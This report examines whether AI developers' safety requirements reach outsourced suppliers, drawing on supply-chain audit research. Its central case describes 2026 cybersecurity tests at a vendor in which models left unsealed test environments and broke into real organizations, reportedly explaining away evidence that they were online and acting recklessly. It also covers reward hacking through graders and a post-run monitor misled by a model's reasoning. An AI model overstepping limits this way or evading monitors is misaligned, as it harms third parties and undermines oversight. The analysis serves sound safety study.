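# Whether AI Safety Requirements Survive Outsourcing to Suppliers

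## What AI developers outsource and what they require of suppliers

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the core models themselves but buy part of the work from other firms. These firms label much of the data, build many of the simulated tasks on which models train, run some of the safety tests and help customers use the finished product. The company that orders such work is the buyer, and the firm that does it is the supplier. Buyers attach conditions to the work, some of which concern safety. These safety requirements govern how a supplier does the work or what the work must achieve. For instance, a buyer may require that a computer used for testing a model have no internet connection.

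A developer can see whether people in its own offices follow such a rule. Once the work moves to another company, often abroad, the developer has to rely on a contract, some documents and perhaps an occasional visit. Clothing and electronics brands have long been in that position, and nearly all the systematic evidence on what happens to a buyer's requirements comes from their suppliers' factories. Applying that evidence to AI work takes inference. Some checks should be easier because AI work leaves computer logs, which a sewing line does not, but many data workers work from home, where inspectors don't go.

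### The outsourced work

Data labeling and rating is the most familiar work that AI developers outsource. Some workers describe raw material so that a model can learn from it. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report in the newspaper Dawn, says that people have to sort and annotate thousands of pieces of material before a system can learn to write an autopsy report. Other workers rate a model's answers, or test whether a chatbot will give instructions for violence. Developers train models toward the answers that raters prefer, so a careless rating can affect a model's behavior. The firms that sell this work are called data vendors. One of them, Covalen, does AI training work for Meta from Dublin (Silva, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, 2026).

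A training environment is a simulated task used for reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Their interviewees mostly said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

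Some sellers are tiny. Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco, makes environments for financial work. Its chief executive says that four of the top five closed-source American labs are paying customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs four to five times as much, which gives buyers a reason to accept shared ones. A fault in a shared environment could then affect several developers' models at once.

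Deccan AI, which has offices in San Francisco and Hyderabad, supplies training data and evaluation work, much of it from experts in India (poweredbyai.app, *Mercor competitor Deccan AI raises $25M, sources experts from India*, 2026). Its job advertisement, *SDE Intern*, sought freelance interns to help design and build training environments, and described the job as ideal for students and engineers early in their careers. Developers are also taking some of this work back. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing", which saves developers the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

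Developers have outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Some of these testers are not commercial suppliers. Anthropic lists as outside testers two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a nonprofit, METR. Others are evaluation vendors, which build or run tests as a business. One such vendor is Irregular, an Israeli security firm. In 2026, models reached real outside systems during its cybersecurity tests.

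The remaining work is ordinary software engineering and deployment, such as connecting a model to a bank's records or writing the scripts that run it. Large IT services firms such as Infosys, in Bengaluru, sell this kind of work to companies worldwide. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, terms from June 2026, cover firms that do professional services for OpenAI or on its behalf, though OpenAI does not name the firms. Their staff may handle data and systems belonging to customers or to OpenAI. Each firm must send OpenAI a list of everyone on the job 15 days before work starts. Nobody on the list may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

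### From the first supplier to the third

A first-tier supplier contracts with the buyer, and lower-tier suppliers contract with other suppliers. Suppose a developer in San Francisco orders 50,000 ratings of medical answers from a data vendor. The vendor handles the software and quality checks and subcontracts half of the ratings to an outsourcing company in Manila. That company doesn't have enough nurses to do the work, so it hires freelance nurses through a local recruitment platform. The data vendor is the first tier, the outsourcing company the second and the platform the third. A freelance nurse who reads the rating instructions has never dealt with the developer, and any rule the developer made has to pass through three companies to reach her.

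Real chains of this type are hard to trace from outside. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organizations, from chip makers to data vendors. They warn that public documents leave out private deals, and their coverage is best around the large model developers, not third-tier suppliers. Buyers could trace these chains better because they can ask their suppliers directly. In *Human Layer of AI*, Runyon (2025) reports advice from Keri Lloyd of Article One Advisors, a human rights consultancy, that buyers of data work should trace the whole subcontracting chain and document how workers fare in the second and third tiers.

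### Four kinds of requirement

Containment means limiting what a model under test can reach. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires giving it computers to attack, and the test system must be sealed off from everyone else's computers. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (version of October 15, 2026) has no clause on sealing off test systems. Its closest provision is a general duty to "identify and mitigate any reasonably foreseeable risks" that a supplier's materials or services may introduce. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, dated June 2025, require suppliers to block all network traffic outside a permitted set, but this rule is meant to protect OpenAI's data. Contracts with particular testing firms may well contain a proper containment clause, but those contracts are private.

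OpenAI's terms on information security are long and specific. A supplier must encrypt the data, require a second proof of identity at login, cut off a departing worker's access within one business day, and report an actual or suspected breach within 48 hours. Suppliers of professional services must report within 24 hours.

A third group of requirements covers the quality of data and labels. OpenAI forbids its suppliers to falsify or mislabel what they deliver, or to hide material facts about where data came from, whether people or machines made it, and any "safety-relevant defects". A more everyday worry is that contractors hired to write tasks will have a chatbot do it. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs, speaking to Barber and Denain, asked "how do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Another worry is that a supplier's grader will let a model cheat. In some programming tasks,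 a model can look up a later version of the program in which the bug is already fixed and copy the answer. If the grader accepts it, training rewards the model for cheating. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating, known as reward hacking, as the most important mark of a good environment.

The fourth subject is the treatment of workers, including their pay, hours, exposure to disturbing material and freedom to complain. OpenAI's code has a section on people who label data or test models, with rules on breaks, psychological support and the right to decline a harmful task without losing pay already owed. None of this is AI safety in itself, since labelers can produce good or bad labels whether or not they are paid fairly. It matters here because most of the evidence on audits is about labor conditions, so what people know about whether suppliers follow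 a buyer's rules comes mainly from rules on wages, hours and fire exits.

Some writers argue that working conditions affect the safety of the resulting AI. Runyon holds that stress and burnout damage data quality. *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*, a post from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies and civil society groups together, also links working conditions to safety. The link is plausible, but neither source gives measurements to support it.

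### How a buyer passes a requirement on

The basic tool is the contract clause, because a buyer can enforce it in court. OpenAI's agreements with suppliers include its Supplier Security Measures, which contain a flow-down clause, a term that obliges a supplier to impose the buyer's requirement on its own subcontractors. The supplier must sign a written agreement with each third party that handles OpenAI's data or supports the service, and the safeguards in that agreement must be "at least as stringent" as OpenAI's. For professional services, OpenAI must also approve each third party in writing before that party can access the data or systems. Prior approval at least ensures that the buyer knows who the subcontractor is, whereas under a flow-down clause alone the buyer is usually not a party to the subcontract and relies on the first-tier supplier to write it in good faith and enforce it.

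A code of conduct sets general standards for every supplier, from companies that make server racks to those that rate chatbot answers. OpenAI's code extends to subcontractors and "sub-tier suppliers", as does Google's *Supplier Code of Conduct*. But the duty to pass the code on is looser than the one in the security terms. OpenAI writes, "Relevant next-tier suppliers shall acknowledge and implement this Code or equivalent standards." A first-tier supplier has some room to decide who counts as relevant, and a subcontractor it leaves out may never see the code.

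Suppliers in turn issue codes of conduct to the firms below them. Scale AI, a San Francisco data vendor, reserves the right in its *Business Partners Code of Conduct* to audit its business partners and send them surveys and questionnaires. A partner that breaks the code must promptly draw up a corrective action plan or arrange training, and may lose Scale AI's business.

Questionnaires are the cheapest tool for overseeing suppliers. OpenAI asks suppliers to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to complete its security questionnaires. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* lists questions for buyers of data work to ask vendors before, during and after a project. The first question in the draft published for comment is "How do you ensure workers are paid above living wage?" Others cover how the vendor tests whether workers have understood a task and who pays for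 looking after them, which matters because a requirement that nobody pays for is unlikely to last.

Partnership on AI's draft guidance did not include expected answers or specify what type of evidence a vendor should show. *Public Comment*, the form the organization used to collect feedback, explains that vendors differ a great deal and that it was wary of "setting an arbitrary ceiling". That is a fair reason, but a buyer who asks an open question without knowing what proof to ask for will mostly get a well-written reply that proves little. Partnership on AI has since finalized the guidance.

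OpenAI may audit a supplier's books, records and facilities, with reasonable notice, during the contract and for a year afterward. A social audit is a private inspection that checks a workplace against a buyer's code of conduct, mainly on labor and safety.

A certificate is a third party's statement that an organization meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security or the newer ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. Business customers, especially American ones, often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period of months. OpenAI wants each supplier to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to review it against a standard such as SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO 27001. Both concern the protection of information,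 so an auditor who follows them has no particular reason to check whether a grader rewards cheating.

### Where the instruments come from

Most of this apparatus is older than the AI industry. By the early 1990s American clothing and shoe brands had moved much of their production to contractors in Asia and Latin America, and journalists and labor groups began to report child labor, locked doors and unpaid overtime in the factories. The brands did not own the factories and at first disclaimed responsibility for them. Levi Strauss adopted a code for its contractors in 1991, and Nike followed in 1992. In 1996 there was a scandal over clothes that teenagers in Honduras had sewn for a line carrying the name of the television host Kathie Lee Gifford. The Clinton administration then brought brands, unions and human rights groups together to agree on common standards, and those talks led to the creation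 in 1999 of the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. SA8000, a certifiable labor standard, had appeared in 1997. To check compliance with their codes, brands sent their own staff or hired accounting and inspection firms, and social auditing grew into an industry. Auditors would typically walk through the factory, check the pay and time records and interview some of the workers.

Electronics companies wrote a joint code on the same pattern in 2004, through a group now called the Responsible Business Alliance. AI companies took the pattern from that code. OpenAI describes its supplier code as aligned with the Alliance's, and Scale AI lists the Alliance's code among its sources, along with Google's. Both companies' codes normally limit work to 60 hours a week, with one day off in seven. This rule suits an assembly line better than it suits a freelancer who rates chatbot answers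 from home and is paid by the task. Scale AI's code also has a clause on tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although the company's business is data. The evidence from factories is quite directly relevant to AI suppliers because the codes are so closely related, but they may not have similar effects in a different kind of workplace.

### Decoupling and the four outcomes

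Sociologists call the gap between an organization's documents and its work decoupling, an idea John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They observed that outsiders expect a proper organization to have certain things, such as a written policy, a safety officer or an evaluation department. They argued that an organization that adopts these looks legitimate and wins money and contracts more easily, whether or not they help with the work. Often they hinder the work or conflict with something else outsiders expect, so the organization keeps the formal structure for show and does its daily work without following it. It also avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. The result is ceremonial compliance, in which documents and rituals satisfy outsiders while the work stays the same.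 This differs from audit fraud, where a supplier forges time records or an auditor sells a good report, because nobody needs to lie.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two gaps in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). The first, which Meyer and Rowan had in mind, is between policy and practice. For example, a data vendor's handbook might forbid raters to paste a client's material into outside chatbots, while the raters do it every day with their supervisors' knowledge. The second gap is between means and ends, where people follow the rule but it does not achieve its purpose. A buyer might require a second person to review every label, and the vendor might comply but show the reviewer the first person's answer and give her four seconds per item. If she just clicks "agree" each time, an audit would still confirm that every label had a second review.

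Bromley and Powell expected the second gap to become more common as outside monitoring grew, because monitoring pushes organizations to carry out their policies without making the policies any better. This should concern buyers who respond to every failure with another audit. Decoupling is not inevitable, though. A compliance officer hired only to please a customer may come to take the job seriously, and some rules work as intended from the start.

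A safety requirement that leaves the buyer can therefore end in four ways. The cases below are invented.

| Outcome | A containment rule at a testing firm | An overtime limit at a clothing factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The requirement never arrives | The engineer who sets up the test network has not heard of the rule | A subcontractor sews the order without ever seeing the code |
| It arrives on paper only | A signed policy forbids internet access, and the test machine is online | The code hangs on the wall, and people work 80 hours |
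| The supplier practices it without effect | Staff check the firewall before each test, but the model gets out through a software download server that the firewall allows | Work stops at 60 hours, and people take a night job elsewhere to make up the pay |
| The supplier practices it and it works | The machine has no route out, and a model that tries to leave fails | Hours fall, and so do exhaustion and injuries |

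The second row shows a gap between policy and practice, and the third a gap between means and ends. The first row shows neither, because the supplier never received the rule and so adopted no policy that its practice could depart from. In the first case, someone has to tell the engineer about the rule. In the second, the buyer needs to inspect the supplier's work or pay enough for the supplier to comply. In the third, the buyer needs a better rule.

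The last three rows can look the same to a buyer, who has the same signed policy on file in each case. Outsiders can see even less of what AI suppliers do. Silva found the effect of the big technology companies' supplier screening unclear because they disclose so little about their vendors and how they oversee them. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI lab, adopted guidelines for buying data work, but this covers only the buyer's side. Researchers who study factories have had much more evidence from suppliers, including inspection records, payrolls and, in some cases, injury counts.

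## A safety requirement lost between developers and a test supplier in 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an evaluation vendor, had built the systems that all the tests ran on. The developers thought those systems were not connected to the internet, but they were. Few failures at an AI supplier are as well documented, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have each published an account.

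Irregular is a small company in Tel Aviv, which Ynet's *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* profiled in March, before any of this was public. It builds simulated computer networks where developers test how good a model is at hacking before they release it. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers switch off the safeguards that would stop a released model from doing this, because they want to measure what the model can do without them. The main protection for everyone else is then that the practice network has no connection to outside systems.

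### What the developers assumed and what Irregular ran

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told its model Claude for each test that the environment was a simulation without internet access. OpenAI (2026) also told its models that they had no internet access, and later said it had meant the tests to be isolated. Telling the models this did not instruct Irregular, the supplier, to do anything. Any instructions Irregular received are in unpublished contracts and messages, so it is unclear whether any developer explicitly told it to close the internet connection.

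Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Its engineers sometimes turn the connection on deliberately, according to *We still have a lot to improve*, Calcalist's interview with Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo. So someone had to choose to seal the system for each test.

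Anthropic has described the error both as a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and as a "misconfiguration". The first implies that the two companies had different ideas of what the setup should be, and the second that they agreed on it but somebody built it wrongly. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that they had not always agreed on them. But its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference on November 3 that the isolation controls had not been configured and that Irregular fixed this the same day. He also cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Both descriptions could be true, since an engineer who doesn't know that a customer wants isolation has no reason to configure it.

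None of the companies has said whose job it was to check. Anthropic wrote that carefully testing every path to the internet before the runs, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read the records more thoroughly. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had been working hard on security since April and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that effort left out evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. For most evaluations, Anthropic used automated tools to review a sample of the records afterward.

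Irregular had little time to review its test records. It typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and delivers the results in 48 to 72 hours. The Anthropic runs that ended in break-ins each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone who waited for a finished record would have been reading it close to the deadline. Real attacks are also hard to spot in these records because the exercises themselves involve hacking, and Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do. This explains fairly well why nobody noticed a model attacking a real company, but not why nobody tried to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run, which would have taken about a minute.

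### How the fault came to light

Irregular learned of the fault from its customer Anthropic. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test system and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own test records on July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them ended in break-ins, four at the same organization. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

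The review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic said on September 9 that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and that the agent had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

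Some of Irregular's test machines had an open connection in January, and some had one in early July, when Meta's model used it. Neither Irregular nor its customers noticed the fault for about half a year. Irregular then repaired it in a day, so the repair was evidently easy, but there had been no check to find the fault.

Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, though the two figures count different sets of tests. Even at such low rates, break-ins can become likely because vendors run so many simulations. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 runs would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one break-in, and ten such batches together would have a 99 percent chance. The rate also includes only the break-ins, although the connection was open whether or not a model used it. A connection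 test would reveal that fault on the first run, while it might take thousands of runs to discover it by waiting for harm.

Irregular did pass the warning on quickly. It notified OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, and it says it told all the developers concerned in late July. That is one advantage of a shared supplier, although the shared supplier is also the reason that one fault reached four developers. The public found out over seven weeks, as Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, pointed out. (Constantin dates the incidents to May, which fits Google's but not Meta's or all of Anthropic's.)

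| Developer | Date of disclosure in 2026 | What the developer disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | July 30, with a fourth incident on September 9 | Break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April, and later the incident from January |
| OpenAI | August 4 | A break-in at a real website whose name matched the fictional target's |
| Meta | August 5 | A break-in at one organization in early July, in which the model changed a website's database |
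| Google | September 18, when the press reported its confirmation | Break-ins at three companies in May |

### One incident or several

Irregular wrote in its August account that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" and that the issue came from a single test scenario, in which the model played a hacker helping a malicious employee steal data. Irregular's engineers had made up a name for the target company, and their background check missed that it matched a real web address. They gave the models the name along with the internal addresses of the practice target. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real website instead.

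Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this. Anthropic says the three incidents it reported in July each involved a different fictional scenario, and only one depended on a matching name. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, it broke into a company after failing to reach its intended target. In its post, Irregular discusses the matching name at length but says little about the other two incidents.

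The remedy depends on whether the problem was limited to one scenario. If it was, Irregular could retire that scenario and check its invented names more carefully. If several scenarios had an open connection, better names would have prevented only some of the break-ins. Irregular's response is consistent with the wider problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

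Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to how Irregular counted incidents. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He is right, and it makes sense to count one fault and several incidents. A developer deciding whether to keep using Irregular needs to know about the fault, while a company whose database a model has opened needs to be told about its own incident, even if many others had the same cause. No reliable total exists, and adding up the disclosures could count the same victim more than once, because Irregular says that models from a few of its customers attacked the same website.

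Woodward also noticed that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name. It blamed human oversight, said that the real site was little known, and warned that a new web address can come to match an invented name after engineers have built a test. Irregular proposes checking the names repeatedly, which would help mainly with the last of these. Woodward complained more broadly that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and included no measure that outsiders could use to judge them. Some of the other criticism is weaker. The Record saw a possible contradiction in Irregular calling manual review insufficient while promising more of it, but Irregular had called it both insufficient and necessary, which is consistent. The Record also reported that the post did not say whether the victims had been notified, but it does.

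Irregular was least forthcoming about Google. In early August it declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In mid-August it wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing. Google's confirmation came about a month after that, although Irregular later said it had told the developers concerned in July. A duty of confidentiality may well explain the silence, but it doesn't explain the statement about all relevant customers, which would have led a reader to conclude that the list was complete.

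The customers also described the fault differently. Meta told CBS News that the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter to Meta on August 7, questioned whether Meta's own containment and monitoring were adequate and asked how Meta authorizes tests with weaker safeguards. The office was right to ask the buyer. Irregular controlled the machines and was best placed to close the connection, but each developer had chosen to send in a model without its usual safeguards and so had a strong reason to make sure the connection was closed.

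### What kind of failure it was

The companies describe a misunderstanding that lasted because neither side ran a check. Of the four outcomes set out earlier, this is closest to the one in which the requirement never arrives. The developers had a clear idea of a sealed system and even wrote it into their instructions to the models, but the machines weren't set up that way. Nothing in these accounts points to faked compliance. Nobody has alleged that Irregular forged a test result or knowingly told a customer that an open system was sealed, and Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection. Ceremonial compliance doesn't fit well either, because Irregular would have to have kept an isolation policy for show while its engineers worked differently.

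If Lahav's account is complete, and Irregular's engineers knew they should isolate the machines but failed to do it, then the requirement reached the company but was lost inside it. The remedy would be much the same, because testing the connection catches an engineer's slip as well as a misunderstanding.

An audit of documents might have caught neither. If an auditor had visited Irregular in June and asked only for paperwork, and the file had contained the developers' prompts and a policy on isolating test systems, the auditor would have read throughout that the models had no internet access. The prompts would have been especially misleading, because a flat statement that there is no internet looks as if somebody has already verified it. If the file had contained no isolation rule, an auditor checking Irregular against its own policies would have had nothing to compare the machines with.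 Even an annual technical inspection could have missed the fault, because Irregular changes the parameters between tests.

Other outside testers did better. In the same month, models also went beyond the limits of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but the institute had given them internet access on purpose, so no isolation rule was lost. According to OpenAI, the tests began on July 25, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that any model had hacked a third party. METR's tests may be quite different from Irregular's, and an initial scan can miss things, as Anthropic's did. Still, outsourcing a test does not by itself make it unsafe, and the institute's monitoring shows that a tester can notice trouble within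 days.

Constantin called the case "a story about supplier management" rather than one about what AI models can do. That is true of the open connection but less true of the harm, which also depended on how the models behaved once they reached the internet. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since Claude had believed what it was told. In September, after more tests, it withdrew part of this judgment, concluding that its models had tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing the task. But it still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

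Experts disagreed about how hard it is to keep models off the internet during tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor that it is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, said that a company could follow every best practice and probably still need new ones. Mittelsteadt's view fits the Irregular case, in which the test environment was open to the internet. Fredrikson's view better fits the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

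### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It had resumed them by August 31, after asking every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. In September it described these practices as requirements for partners. The published list does not specify what proof a tester must provide, so the second and third columns below are inferences about what a buyer could check.

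| What Anthropic asks for | What a buyer could verify | What rests on the tester's promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sealed environment by default, connected only to the model's own interface, with the access keys kept outside | Whether a request from inside the test machine gets out | That the machines in the real runs have the same settings |
| A check of the configuration before every evaluation | An automatic, dated record of each check | The check itself, if it leaves no record |
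| An attempt by the model to escape, before the real runs and under close human supervision | The transcript of the attempt | The supervision |
| Confirmation that the exercise can be solved | A worked solution that the buyer can run | That the target stays online in later runs |
| A prompt that sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries | The wording of the prompt | That the tester uses the same prompt in every run |
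| Live monitoring that alerts a person and ends any run that leaves its limits | Whether a planted violation stops the run | That the monitor is always on and someone answers the alert |

The check before every evaluation is the practice that most directly addresses the 2026 fault, but also the one that could most easily become a formality. An engineer under a 48-hour deadline who only has to tick a box marked "isolation verified" will sometimes tick it without testing. A program that tries to reach the internet and blocks the run if it connects would be much harder to skip, and it would leave a record that the tester could send to the buyer. Anthropic asks for verification but doesn't specify which kind.

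The rule about solvable exercises responds to a failure in at least two of the incidents, where Claude started looking elsewhere because it could not reach the practice target. The rule about prompts corrects Anthropic's own practice. The old prompts said that there was no internet access. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet", which applies whether or not a connection exists. A buyer can verify the wording by reading it, but a tester could comply fully and the rule could still fail, because a model may not obey the prompt. Anthropic ran simulations that included an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. In one replication, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models behaved in such ways about 30 percent of the time.

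Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A tester could install the weaker type and truthfully report that it monitors every run, so a buyer who wants to verify that the monitoring works would have to test the monitor.

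Some tests will still need the internet. For those, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes out of bounds. This is sensible, since a flat ban would make some tests less realistic. But the internet setting will again vary from test to test, and two companies will again have to agree on it.

### The promised reviews

Irregular said in August that it would publish a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI said it looked forward to taking part. On November 3 the paper still had no publication date, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI also promised to review its own approach to third-party testing, including how it agrees on scope with testers and sets expectations for isolation. No results of that review appear to be public. OpenAI's supplier code, dated more than two months after the promise, has no containment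 clause.

METR's investigation could settle more. By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks to interview employees and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal August risk report and did not investigate the incidents. For now, nearly everything known about the fault comes from Irregular and its customers. Anthropic's account is somewhat more credible because the company kept looking and published a further incident and a harsher judgment of its own models.

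Irregular seems to have lost little business over the fault. None of the three developers that had come forward by August 9 had announced a change in its relationship with the company, according to Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models*. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said that Irregular had lost no clients and that its ties with them had grown stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but no customer is known to have left. Developers may have few other firms to turn to for this work. If so, threatening to leave would do little to make a supplier check its machines.

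## What happens below the first supplier

Irregular dealt directly with the developers whose models it tested, so any of them could have asked it about the internet connection. A buyer usually has no direct contact with a subcontractor and depends on its first-tier supplier to act on its behalf.

### Complying and enforcing

*Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains* (Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues, 2015) calls the first-tier supplier's position the double agency role. In economics, an agent is somebody who acts on another's behalf and usually knows more about the work than the party paying for it. In its primary role, the first-tier supplier meets the buyer's requirements in its own operations. In its secondary role, it gets its own suppliers to meet them. A clothing factory fulfills the primary role when it keeps its sewing line to 60 hours a week, and the secondary role when it checks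 the time records of the workshop that dyes its cloth.

A supplier has much less reason to enforce a buyer's rules on its subcontractors than to follow them itself. It may lose the customer if it breaks a rule, but letting a subcontractor break one saves the cost of inspections and keeps a cheap source of labor, and the buyer will probably never find out. Wilhelm and colleagues concluded from three case studies that buyers should reward suppliers separately for compliance and enforcement, and learn more about what second-tier suppliers do.

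Few buyers do much to make their suppliers pass requirements on. In *Cascading Sustainability in Multi-tier Supply Chains*, Wilhelm and Villena (2021) studied a large European electronics company they call Tronics, one of the strictest electronics brands buying in China. Tronics drops suppliers whose own violations keep recurring, but not suppliers that fail to pass its requirements on. For *On the riskiness of lower-tier suppliers*, Villena and Gioia (2018) conducted 165 interviews at three multinationals, nine of their first-tier suppliers and 22 lower-tier suppliers. The lower-tier firms dealt with labor and environmental problems passively at best, because they saw few consequences for ignoring them. Many buyers could not have imposed consequences, because they didn't know who their lower-tier suppliers were. In a 2015 survey of 525 companies cited by Villena and Gioia, 73.5 percent of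 respondents could not identify their second- and third-tier suppliers.

Wilhelm and Villena compared audit records with survey answers from 134 of Tronics's Chinese suppliers and found no general tendency for suppliers that broke the rules to do less to enforce them on their own suppliers. One supplier that exceeded the 60-hour limit did see its own violation as an obstacle, asking researchers, "so how could we ask our own suppliers to do so?" But among suppliers that sold a moderate to large share of their output to Tronics, those with more violations reported doing more to select and monitor their own suppliers responsibly. Wilhelm and Villena attribute this to Tronics's power over dependent suppliers whose violations auditors had found. This pattern did not hold for critical violations, such as missing machine safeguards.

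Suppliers may have overstated how well they police their own suppliers. They rated themselves an average of 4.07 out of 5, although auditors had found an average of 9.5 violations in the plants they ran themselves. The researchers promised anonymity, but Tronics sent out the survey, and a supplier that depended on Tronics and had done badly in an audit had the most reason to give a pleasing answer. The researchers did not survey the second-tier firms. The result is therefore decent evidence against writing off every supplier with violations, but only weak evidence that such suppliers enforce anything.

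Help from buyers may matter more than a clean record. In the same survey, suppliers that had received more training and rewards from customers reported monitoring their own suppliers more. Silva et al. (2025), who studied agricultural supply chains, also see first-tier suppliers as useful for passing better farming practices to the firms below them. How well this works may depend largely on how close first-tier suppliers are to those firms. Razak et al. (2025) found that first-tier suppliers in Ghana's cocoa and fruit trades were culturally and institutionally distant from the suppliers below them, which made social standards harder to enforce.

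### Orders that go to unapproved factories

In November 2012, a fire killed more than 100 workers at Tazreen Fashions, a clothing factory in Bangladesh. Labels and documents in the ruins linked the factory to Walmart and Sears. According to SOMO's *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry*, both companies said they had no relationship with the factory and that other suppliers had sent work there without their authorization.

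Such claims are hard to check from a buyer's records because the factory will not appear in them. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, instead uses data from a middleman in Asia that places orders for clothing brands, mostly lesser-known ones in North America. The middleman kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. Suppliers could subcontract as long as they told the buyer, but in practice they told the buyer only when the subcontractor was on the list.

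After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,129 people, the middleman began to record which orders went to unapproved factories. This took little extra effort because its staff already inspected the clothes in every order during production, including those made in unapproved factories. When a supplier had sent the work elsewhere, it told the inspector where to go. The middleman did not tell suppliers about the new record or penalize them, so they had little reason to hide where the work was done.

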